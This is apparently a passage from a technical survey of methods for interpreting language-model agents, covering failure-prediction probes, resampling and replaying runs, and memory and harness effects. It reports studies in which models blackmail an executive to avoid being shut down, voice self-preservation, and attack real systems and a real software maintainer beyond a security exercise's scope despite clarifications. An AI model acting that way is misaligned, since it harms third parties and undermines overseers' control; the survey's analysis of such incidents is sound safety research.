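Training sets the weight $\rho$ separately for each feature. Half of the state is gone after one token when $\rho = 0.5$, and after about 69 tokens when $\rho = 0.99$.

Most features were fast. The slowest ones predicted the subject of a text nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels. The method adds one number per feature, about 16,000 in all. At the same dictionary size, Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion parameters and reconstructs activations less accurately.

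Even so, these timescales are short for an agent. Luo and colleagues trained on stretches of 256 tokens and capped $\rho$ at 0.999, which limits the half-life to about 700 tokens. Prompts in the agent tasks that Tan and colleagues studied averaged more than 12,000 tokens. Over 12,000 tokens, a feature that did not switch on again would keep less than a hundred-thousandth of its state.

### Predicting that a run will fail

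A researcher may also want to read a property of the whole run, such as whether it will succeed. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict failure in agents that played a crafting game or bought items in a simulated shop. For two of the three models in the crafting game, the probes reached an AUC of 0.86 and 0.81 after one round. At that stage, predictors that used only outward signs, such as error messages and output length, were barely better than chance. For one model in the shop, the probes' AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.90 by the third round.

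The researchers never tested a probe on a task from its own training data. This prevents a probe from memorising tasks, but it can still learn what hard tasks look like. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the easy task nine times and the hard one once. A predictor could ignore the run and give every attempt at the hard task the same high risk of failure and every attempt at the easy one the same low risk.

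The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of a failed run and a successful one, in which the failed run gets the higher risk. Ties count as half. There are 10 failures and 10 successes, so 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, and the predictor is right.
- In 1 pair it is the other way round, and the predictor is wrong.
- In 18 pairs both runs are attempts at the same task, so they tie and count as 9.

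The AUC is therefore 0.90, but on either task alone it is 0.50, and the predictor can't tell which attempt will fail. With more tasks, same-task pairs become very rare. If they make up a share $s$ of all pairs, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = s\,\text{AUC}_{\text{same task}} + (1-s)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{different tasks}}.$$

In the researchers' data, $s$ was at most 0.00068. At that value, going from guessing to perfect prediction within tasks would raise the pooled figure by only 0.0003. A predictor based on difficulty alone scored 0.945 on about 80,000 runs of a coding agent.

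The researchers then probed the internal states of two models that had attempted each of 500 software tasks ten times. After one, three, five and ten turns, the probes scored about 0.51 on average within tasks, which is close to chance. The same activations revealed almost perfectly how long the run was and which code repository it concerned. A predictor that used only the run's length so far beat the best probe across the pooled tasks, but it was also at chance within individual tasks.

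The same procedure worked perfectly when the researchers planted the outcome in the data, so a broken method doesn't explain the null result. For one of the models, they could rule out a within-task AUC above about 0.55. A weaker signal may exist, and a nonlinear probe might find more.

This doesn't show that Ruan and colleagues' results come from task difficulty. They studied smaller models on different tasks, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures are easier to predict in weaker agents. Predictions from observable behaviour also improved later in the run, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten on one set of coding runs. Ruan and colleagues recorded four or eight attempts at every task, so they already have the data to calculate the within-task figure.

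### Finding the step that went wrong

Task difficulty can't help a probe choose between steps of the same run. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave small language models records of failed runs by groups of agents and asked them to name the earliest step that caused each failure. The researchers also trained a probe on each model's activations at the end of every step and took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

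| Average length of run | Best prompting method for each model | Probe on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 steps | 11–24% correct | 37–48% correct |
| 29 steps | 4–18% correct | 18–29% correct |

On the short runs, random guessing would be right about 11% of the time, so some of these models hardly beat chance when asked directly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the failure than their answers show.

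The researchers support this with an intervention that doesn't use the probe. Some attention heads tend to attend most to the faulty step, and others contribute most to the model's answer. They chose a step by majority vote across the first group, then pushed the second group towards naming it. This beat every prompting method for all seven models on both sets of runs, though usually not the probe. So the activations contain information that can improve the answer, even if the model doesn't normally use it.

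But the comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples, while the prompted models had none. The researchers also used labels to choose the heads that voted. They don't report how well a rule based only on a step's position would do. If mistakes tend to come early, "always choose the second step" might score well, and the probe could learn a similar rule because activations carry plenty of information about position. The percentages are multiples of 1/63 and 1/28, which suggests that the two test sets had only 63 and 28 runs.

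Larger models are also better at answering directly. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic got 43–52% right on the short runs and 25–39% on the long ones, mostly matching or beating the probes on small models. The gap in accuracy between probes and direct answers may therefore largely reflect the weakness of small models. All of these models were reading other agents' runs, so the results don't show whether an agent's own activations indicate when it is making a mistake.

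### Which layers matter later in a run

The layers that matter to a computation may also change during a run. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, skipped one layer at a time while models processed research, coding and spreadsheet tasks. They measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. If $C_l$ is the normal contribution of layer $l$ and $\tilde C_l$ its contribution when the model skips layer $s$, the effect is

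$$E(s,l) = \max_{p}\frac{\lVert C_l - \tilde C_l\rVert}{\lVert C_l\rVert},$$

where $p$ ranges over positions in the text. In the first turn, skipping a layer mostly affected a few others close to it. By the fourth turn, it affected many layers throughout the network. The middle and deep layers, which had hardly influenced later predictions at first, now mattered a great deal.

If this is right, a circuit found in a run's first step may be incomplete by the fourth. Cui and Luo attribute the change to the task's growing complexity, but the length of the text could also contribute. The text grows with every turn, and $E$ is the largest effect at any position. A maximum over 10,000 positions will tend to exceed one over 1,000 even if the network works the same way, and they report no comparison between texts of equal length.

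The shift also appeared when Qwen3 processed runs from another model, Minimax-M2, so it didn't depend on a model reading its own run. As with Gemma's replayed conversations, the accumulated text was enough to produce it.

A researcher could separate length from complexity by padding the first turn with irrelevant text until it is as long as the fourth. If skipping a layer then had effects as widespread as in the fourth turn, length would be the more likely explanation. If the effects stayed local, that would support Cui and Luo's view that the model uses more of its layers as the task becomes more complex.

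## Replaying and resampling runs to find what mattered

One run can't show what caused its outcome, because most agents choose their actions partly at random. Anthropic described an example in September 2026. During a security exercise, a misconfiguration gave its models access to the real internet, and an internal research model broke into other people's systems, reasoning that it was working in a full replica of the internet. It eventually realised that the systems were real and stopped at once. When the researchers reran parts of the run, the model carried on attacking in most of the continuations, so the original stop may have been luck rather than a reliable effect of the realisation.

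To resample a run, a researcher cuts it at some point, lets the agent continue from there many times, and compares how the continuations end.

Let $V(h)$ be the probability of success when the agent continues from history $h$, and let $Q(h,a)$ be the probability once it has chosen action $a$ but hasn't yet seen the result. Each step then changes the chance of success by

$$V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)=\underbrace{Q(h_t,a_t)-V(h_t)}_{\text{the agent's choice}}+\underbrace{V(h_{t+1})-Q(h_t,a_t)}_{\text{the environment's response}}.$$

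Suppose the kettle agent buys a suitable kettle in 80 of 100 continuations from the home page, and in 70 of 100 after it clicks "Kitchen". The shop then returns a page with a broken filter menu, and only 40 of 100 continuations from there succeed. The page lowered the estimated success rate by 30 percentage points and the click by only 10, though a person reading this run might blame the click. The click may even have done no harm, because the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 6 points.

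### Which sentences lead to blackmail

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled the reasoning that models write before they act. At this stage, the only new input to the model is its own text, so resampling doesn't require restarting a website. In the test scenario they used, an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair.

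For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They cut each one at every sentence and let the model continue 100 times. Another model sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The importance of a sentence $S_i$ is then

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

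Here $A_{S_i}$ is the type of response when the sentence stays, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the type when the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. The condition keeps only replacements that differ in meaning from the original. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum p\ln(p/q)$, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. With only two outcomes, the divergence is about 0.002 if the blackmail rate falls from 60% to 57%, and 0.18 if it falls to 30%.

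By this measure, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. One reason is that a model often writes the same thing again a few lines later, so cutting the sentence once doesn't remove the idea. The researchers therefore looked through each continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it was close enough, they cut there and let the model continue again. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives.

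A stricter formula then uses only continuations in which the content never comes back:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_j\not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j\ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind of sentence in all four models. Removing them barely changed the response (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive to threaten exposure, mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences justify a choice the model makes for other reasons.

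The result for plans follows partly from how the stricter formula is defined. The formula keeps only continuations that never mention threatening the executive, and those are unlikely to end in blackmail. This doesn't apply to self-preservation, since a model can blackmail someone without writing about its survival. But removing a sentence about survival still leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, and they could supply the same motive. The researchers call their result a null finding about the written statements and don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation inside the network.

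### Edits the model wouldn't have made

Earlier studies often tested a model's written reasoning by inserting a sentence into it by hand. Such an edit is usually off-policy, meaning the model wouldn't plausibly have written that sentence at that point. To make an on-policy edit, a researcher samples many possible next sentences from the model and keeps one with the desired meaning.

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy sentences by inserting ones that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in another run. They changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. On-policy sentences had larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar in a whistleblowing scenario and at randomly chosen positions.

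The immediate effects of on-policy and off-policy insertions were much closer. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan right after 67% of on-policy insertions and 62% to 65% of off-policy ones. Many off-policy sentences therefore redirected the model briefly, but it then seems to have returned to its earlier plan.

The network computes the same activations for the same words whether the model sampled them or a person typed them, so the advantage of on-policy sentences must come from their wording or from how well they fit the preceding text. The handwritten sentences were generic ("Actually, I'm not sure about this"), and more specific ones might have worked better.

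Models can also recover from much stranger edits. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine models in seven ways, such as inserting random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or a false mathematical fact. They made each change at five points and sampled eight continuations. The models usually still reached the right answer, though early edits did more harm and smaller models recovered less well. All nine models had solved every problem before the edits, which made recovery easier.

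As with the thermostat, a stable result can hide a lot of correction. Recovering from some edits made the reasoning more than three times as long. Expressions of doubt, such as "wait", seemed to help the models recover, and rewording the reasoning without them lowered accuracy.

### Moving reasoning to another prompt

Resampling can also trace an influence that a model never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the model chose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

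The researchers then copied the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on. They compare this to activation patching, with text in place of activations. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as sentences were added. They conclude that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

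Some of this rise would occur without any hint, because each piece of reasoning ended in the wrong answer, and copying more of it should make that answer more likely. Comparing this rise with the rise from reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much the hint added.

The same test can be run on an agent. A researcher could give the kettle agent its £30 limit, let it work for ten steps, then delete the limit from the prompt and resample the steps that follow. If the agent still tends to stay under £30, the limit has affected its later choices through the ten steps already in its history.

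### Restarting an environment

To resume a run at step $t$, a researcher needs both the history $h_t$ and the state of the environment $E_t$. If the harness saves only the history, the history may include adding a kettle to the basket while the shop's basket is empty. A researcher who runs a copy of the shop on their own computer can save its whole state and restore it before each continuation.

If the saved state includes the seed of the shop's random-number generator, every continuation that sends the same requests will get the same server errors. This is useful for comparing two actions under the same conditions. To estimate $Q$, however, the researcher must use a new seed for each continuation so that the environment's responses can vary.

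On a live website, a researcher can't return the site to an earlier state and rerun the agent from there many times. An order may already have gone through, and the shop may block an agent that makes the same visit a hundred times. The researcher can still resample the agent's next action, which requires only the saved text of the run, or have another language model imitate the site's replies, though the imitation may leave out whatever made the original run go wrong.

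Even when restarting works, resampling takes a lot of compute. Sampling 100 continuations from each step of a 30-step run produces 3,000 partial runs. Together they contain 46,500 steps, as many as 1,550 full runs. Halving the sampling error would take four times as many continuations.

Anthropic examined a run with about 1,880 actions. At 100 partial runs per action, resampling all of it would have taken about 188,000 partial runs. Its researchers instead chose a few points and resampled short stretches. Macar and colleagues also say their method's main limitation is the amount of computation it requires, and they suggest concentrating the samples where they are most useful.

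Pooling many runs can also reduce the amount of resampling needed. Macar and colleagues had a small model decide whether to interview job candidates. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a CV but resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged their effects. Calling a candidate overqualified made rejection more likely. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. The same approach might work for agents if a researcher can group similar steps, such as every decision to open a category page.

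### What would have happened in this run

Resampling estimates what tends to happen from a given point, which can differ from what would have happened in one particular run if the agent had acted differently and everything else that depended on chance had stayed the same.

Suppose a shop's pages A and B each load half the time. The agent clicks A, and it fails to load. Whether B would have loaded depends on how the failures are related. If a single fault takes down both pages, B would have failed too. If the pages fail independently, B had a 50% chance of loading. If exactly one page works at any time, B would have loaded. Each page loads half the time in all three cases, so no number of separate trials of A and B can tell them apart.

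Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, deal with this by adding an explicit term for chance. Their method covers processes with a small, known set of states and actions. The next state is

$$S_{t+1}=g(S_t,A_t,U_t),$$

where $U_t$ stands for everything that chance decides at that step. The transition that actually occurred narrows down what $U_t$ can have been. The researcher then changes the action and applies $g$ with the same $U_t$.

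As the two pages show, many choices of $g$ fit the same transition probabilities and give different answers. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore assume one particular form, the Gumbel-Max model:

$$S_{t+1}=\arg\max_{s}\big\{\log P(s\mid S_t,A_t)+U_{t,s}\big\}.$$

Each possible next state is scored by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to its log probability, and the state with the highest score occurs. Another outcome can replace the observed one only if the new action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the observed outcome's. Pages A and B have the same probabilities, so under this model B would have failed too.

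Given this assumption, the method finds the best way to change at most $k$ actions in a recorded sequence. It works backwards from the end. At each state, it either keeps the recorded action or uses one of the remaining changes, whichever gives the better expected result. The researchers tried it on data from cognitive behavioural therapy, where the result might be that changing two choices would have helped a patient more.

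The assumed causal model can change counterfactual probabilities in ways the data don't support. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example with three states. The observed transition contains no information about which of the two unobserved outcomes would have been more likely from another starting state, but the Gumbel-Max model raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other.

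A web agent's environment has no short list of states, and nobody knows its transition probabilities. But a researcher with a copy of the shop and a saved random-number generator doesn't have to assume a form for $g$, because the shop's own program serves as $g$. They can change the click and run the program again.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a security exercise with internet access. The model tried to attack a software maintainer unrelated to the exercise, whom it described as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The obvious explanation for the attack is that the model thought the maintainer wasn't real.

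In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the run. During long tasks, the harness replaces earlier history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a harmful action, corrected wording that described real people as simulated, and inserted up to 16 clarifications indicating in different ways that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced all the replies to the model's actions, so the replays couldn't affect anyone.

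The clarifications changed what the model said. With about four of them, it would usually answer, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But they didn't change what it did. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every one of 25 replays, counting preparation as continuing. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, it continued in 3 of 25. (With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

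So a mistaken belief about the maintainer doesn't seem to explain the behaviour. But the edited summary still contained the plan, and the model may have carried on with it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in only nine of the institute's 43 original runs. If those runs are comparable, much of what led to the attack happened before the point where the replays began. Replays from an earlier summary could help find it.

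The researchers also paused the 25 replays after every turn to ask the model about the maintainer. The longer the attack went on, the more often the model said the maintainer was simulated. New evidence didn't justify this change. Another model reviewed what the simulator had returned and judged that it counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, and supported a link in only 1. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engages in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, though they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect.

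Anthropic got similar results for a different incident involving the same model. At one point in that run, the model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 11% of continuations. Evidence that it was real raised this to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. One line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

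The researchers also inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came at the end of the history, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own actions make it more likely to keep going.

Those three turns may have been off-policy, though. If they came from the original run, the model wrote them without seeing the reminder. The edited history would then show an agent ignoring an instruction for three turns, although the model usually obeys it at once. A better test would insert the reminder, let the model continue, and look at the runs in which it doesn't stop.

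Replays also become less informative when a model recognises them. In just 9% of the replays, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool replies were simulated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra considered this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

### From a decisive step to the network

Resampling treats the network as a function that turns text into a distribution of continuations. It can identify an instruction, a sentence or a web page that changes this distribution, but not the attention heads or MLPs that respond to it. Two networks with different internals could give the same results in every replay. Resampling also can't detect a motive that never affects the text, or show whether Mythos 5 "believed" the maintainer was simulated in any sense beyond saying so.

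For its own incidents, Anthropic therefore also looked at the model's activations. One tool describes an activation in ordinary language, and another measures how closely it resembles the activations that usually precede a given word. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 sometimes sounded more certain than its internal state warranted. But the first tool can produce false descriptions, and the second only scores single words. Anthropic trusts these tools and resampling less than reading the model's reasoning and asking it questions, mainly because researchers have more experience with the latter two methods.

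The two approaches could be more useful together. A researcher could first resample to find a step where the agent's choice sharply lowers the chance of success, then freeze the history there and patch activations within that one decision. Resampling could also improve the probes that predict failure. A probe trained to predict how much each step changes $V$, rather than whether the whole run succeeds, would benefit much less from detecting that a task is hard.

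## Memory and computation kept outside the network

A researcher who resumes a saved run has to restore the agent's files as well as its prompt, because a file that the network hasn't read for twenty steps may still affect the agent's later actions.

### A note in a file

Suppose a user asks the shopping agent to buy "the kettle Sam wants". At step 2, the agent opens an email in which Sam asks for a blue kettle under £30. At step 3, it writes "Sam: blue kettle, max £30" to a file called notes.txt. To save space, the harness keeps only the ten latest steps in the prompt, so by step 20 neither the email nor the note is still in the prompt. At step 21, the agent opens notes.txt, and at step 22 it turns down a kettle that costs £34.

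| | Step 20, before it reads the note | Step 22, after it reads the note |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | General habits, such as how to shop and when to look for notes | The same |
| Activations | The current page and recent steps, but not the limit | The limit, computed from the text of the note |
| File | The limit | The limit |
| Harness | The rule that drops old steps, the tool that opens files, and a standing instruction that mentions notes.txt | The same |

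A probe for the price limit should find nothing at step 20, because the network has no direct access to the limit at that point, though the agent's recent clicks may carry an indirect trace of it if they reflect a preference for cheap kettles. At step 22, patching might identify the attention heads that move the £30 from the note to the position where the model judges the price. That would explain why the agent rejected the kettle given the note, but not why the note contains £30.

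A change to any of the four can change the purchase. If someone edits the note to £40 at step 15 and the random draws stay the same, the activations up to step 20 will too, but the agent will probably buy the £34 kettle. If the standing instruction no longer mentions notes.txt, the agent may never open it. These effects don't settle whether the file is part of the mechanism.

In the equations for the loop, the file belongs to the environment's state $E_t$. The policy now acts on a shortened prompt $c_t$ instead of the full history:

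$$c_t = v(h_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(c_t).$$

Two runs with the same $c_t$ but different files have identical activations now and can still diverge later.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent's memory to a belief state, a summary of the history that the agent uses in place of the full state of the world, which it can't observe. Ideally, the summary keeps everything that matters for choosing the next action. Sam's note falls short if the email also ruled out a brand, because the agent can't recover that detail from the note.

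### Counting on a tape

Leahy predicted that advanced systems would move much of their cognition into the environment. Sam's note moves only a fact there, but an agent can also move part of a computation. The simplest case is a fixed rule that reads one cell of a tape at a time:

- If the cell contains 1, write 0 and move one cell to the left.
- If the cell contains 0, write 1 and stop.

Whenever there is something to count, the harness starts the rule at the right-hand end of the tape. If the tape contains 0111, which is 7 in binary, the rule turns the three 1s into 0s and the remaining 0 into a 1, then stops. The tape now contains 1000, which is 8.

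The rule can't count by itself because it keeps no information between readings. If it had eight internal states, it could distinguish at most eight counts without the tape. With a 20-cell tape, it can count to 1,048,575 without any internal memory. Someone could therefore understand the rule completely and still not know the current count, because the count is stored only on the tape.

### A language model in a universal computer

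Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a language model, which reads inputs of limited length, is equivalent to a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) if it always gives the same output for the same input. Schuurmans then connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an outside memory and showed that the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine. With the right starting tape, such a machine can carry out any computation that any computer can.

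The machine has 15 states and two tape symbols. The memory holds the tape, the current position and one prompt for each state. The system works in a cycle:

1. The harness fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol at the current position.
2. The model completes the prompt. Its answer contains a symbol to write, a direction to move and the name of the next state.
3. Simple text-matching code extracts these instructions and updates the memory.

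In state A with the symbol 0, for example, the correct answer is to write 0, move right and go to state B. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state responds the same way to both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model answered every one correctly. That completes the proof, because the model never receives any other prompt.

The network only picks the right line from a short table. The harness does the rest, including the arithmetic on the tape position. Some other models failed even at picking the line, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

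Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) later acknowledged, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, that this outside processing weakened the first result, and they removed the text-matching code. In the new version, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a short stretch of a long string, the harness appends the model's output to the end of the string, and the reading position advances by one symbol. The model correctly applied all 2,027 rules that this version needs. The string must still be able to grow without limit, so most of it can lie outside what the network reads at any one time.

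### Questions with no general answer

Unusually, the 2023 system's network is completely understood in the sense that a list of 29 cases covers every response it will ever have to give. Even so, there is no general method for predicting what the whole system will eventually do.

The standard proof concerns whether a program ever halts. Suppose a checker could take any starting tape and always determine correctly whether the machine will halt. Because the machine is universal, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own description and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist, and the question is undecidable.

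Other questions about long-run behaviour are also undecidable. An agent could simulate a Turing machine and email a customer if and only if the simulation halts. A checker that could always tell whether an agent will ever send an email would therefore solve the halting problem.

This proof requires unlimited memory. A system with $M$ bits of memory in total has at most $2^M$ configurations, and a deterministic system that returns to an earlier configuration will repeat itself forever. With limited memory, the question is therefore answerable in principle by running the system until it halts or repeats a configuration. This method is far too slow in practice even for tiny memories, because 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of plain text, allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ configurations.

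The theorem also implies little about any particular agent. It rules out a single method that works for every starting tape, but many individual cases are easy to settle. If the harness stops every run after 50 steps, the run will end, whatever the network does. If the agent has no way of sending email, it won't send any. Ordinary programming languages are universal too, and people still prove useful things about individual programs.

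### Park's argument from irreducibility

A different argument also applies to finite systems. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after a million steps is to go through all million. Peter Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that an advanced agent interacting with its environment will plausibly be computationally irreducible. Even with a full description of the environment, the most efficient way to predict the agent would be to run it there, and data about its internals would not make the prediction more efficient.

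Park's case rests on an analogy with ecosystems and brains. Ecologists often can't predict how an invasive species will affect an ecosystem, though they may be able to explain the outcome afterwards. Park also blames irreducibility for the failure of the Human Brain Project, which cost $1.6 billion and fell far short of its aim of simulating a brain. These examples don't prove that an agent is irreducible, and a project of that size can fail for many other reasons.

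Park makes an exception for coarse-grained models, which ignore most of the detail, but expects their predictions to be limited in scope. A reader called Erik took up this exception in the comments. Someone who knows roughly how the game-playing program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its individual moves without running it. Similarly, a researcher might find a computation that checks whether the model is still in a test environment, and see the model's behaviour change when they alter the result. Erik thought this example optimistic but saw nothing in Park's argument to rule it out, and compared the argument to impossibility results that sometimes don't matter in practice. Park replied that researchers would need a lot of luck to find such facts quickly. By then they were disagreeing about how hard it is to find useful facts inside a network,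 which irreducibility doesn't settle.

Two physicists had already studied how irreducible systems can have predictable features. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and every cell updates at once according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. For a detailed rule $f_A$, they looked for a way $C$ of summarising blocks of cells and a new rule $f_B$ for the summaries such that

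$$C\big(f_A^{\,T\cdot t}\, a\big) = f_B^{\,t}\, C(a).$$

Running the detailed system for $T$ steps from state $a$ and then summarising must give the same result as summarising $a$ first and then running the simpler rule for one step.

They found such a pair for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random in fine detail. But if each block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which solid regions of 1s steadily shrink from their edges. So it's easy to predict what happens to the large solid regions.

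Another of their examples, rule 110, is a universal computer. Israeli and Goldenfeld show that it never produces the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. This guarantee is permanent, even though the system's long-run behaviour is undecidable in general. But they call the resulting coarse-grained dynamics trivial, and a researcher can't choose which properties of a system can be guaranteed. "The agent never spends more than £30" might be easy to establish for one agent and require an infeasible amount of computation to check for another.

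### Same model, different harness

Experiments can measure how much an agent's behaviour depends on what surrounds the model. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 software-repair tasks under two configurations of one harness. In the first, the harness gave the model the full history and the run stopped when that history no longer fitted in the context window (the maximum length of text the model can read at once). In the second, the harness shortened older tool results as the window filled. In one run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. It also responded when the model kept repeating a failing command, and handled a few predictable command problems.

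| Context window in tokens | Solved with full history | Solved with managed history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, the second configuration solved 29 more tasks than the first using the same weights, but it made no difference with the largest window. Much of the gain probably came from the model being able to continue, since it took about twice as many turns under the second configuration when the window was smallest. Lewis changed several features at once and ran each task only once per configuration, so the results don't show which feature helped or how much scores would vary between runs.

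Random variation matters a lot when comparing harnesses. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, kept the instructions nearly identical across three harnesses but let each use its own tools, file loading and retry logic. Success rates for the same model differed by up to 8 percentage points, but they ran each combination of model and harness only once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared changing the harness with rerunning the same one. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of task outcomes, the same as rerunning it. Changing the model altered 26%.

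The two sets of results are compatible if the harness matters most when memory is short, as Lewis's table suggests. Liu and Han also found exceptions for particular pairs of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of tasks. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. A researcher who looked only inside the network might explain why the response was so long, but would miss the harness's part in the failure.

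Harnesses with similar success rates can give the network very different inputs. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of the three harnesses, sends about 800. Changing the format of one list made Aghzal and colleagues' probes much worse, so a probe or circuit found under one harness needs to be tested again under another.

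Some harnesses also run part of the computation outside the network. In Lin, Ang and colleagues' *Context as an Environment* (2026), the harness stores the complete history in a log and keeps large results as variables in a running Python program. The model writes code to search and process them, and receives only what the code prints. In one example, an agent planning a trip writes code that stores the available flights, finds the user's earlier request for economy class, and prints the cheapest suitable flight. Python compares the prices, so patching the network would not reveal that comparison, though it might reveal what led the model to write the code.

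With Qwen3.8-Max, this system scored 73.1% on questions about conversation histories of 10 million tokens, which are too long for any current model's context window. The network can answer such questions only because the program outside it selects what to show it.

### Traces left for other agents

Agents can also affect one another through a shared store without exchanging messages. Biologists call this stigmergy and first described it in termites, which respond to what other termites have already built. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) gives a general definition with four parts: an agent, a medium, a trace that the agent's action leaves in the medium, and a rule that links the trace to later actions. For language-model agents, the medium can be a shared document, a code repository or a list of tasks, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

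In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens when nobody tells the agents that others exist. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store that each agent's instructions described as its own workspace. Two of the agents each had half of the same problem. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one agent had to add the digits of 861298 and the other those of 659838. Both had to report the product of the two sums, but neither knew the other's number.

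In an experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, two agents with a shared store had to submit the product of their sums, 34 and 39. Each agent found the store empty and saved its own sum. When they listed the contents again, each saw an entry it hadn't written, read it, and submitted the correct product, 1,326. The team built the experiment twice, independently. Both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had a private store that worked the same way, no pair succeeded in either version.

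When the researchers deleted a standard instruction from the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of GPT-6 Astra runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. Patching the first agent's network at the final step might show how it multiplies 34 by 39, but not that the 39 came from another network or that the agent found it only because of that instruction.

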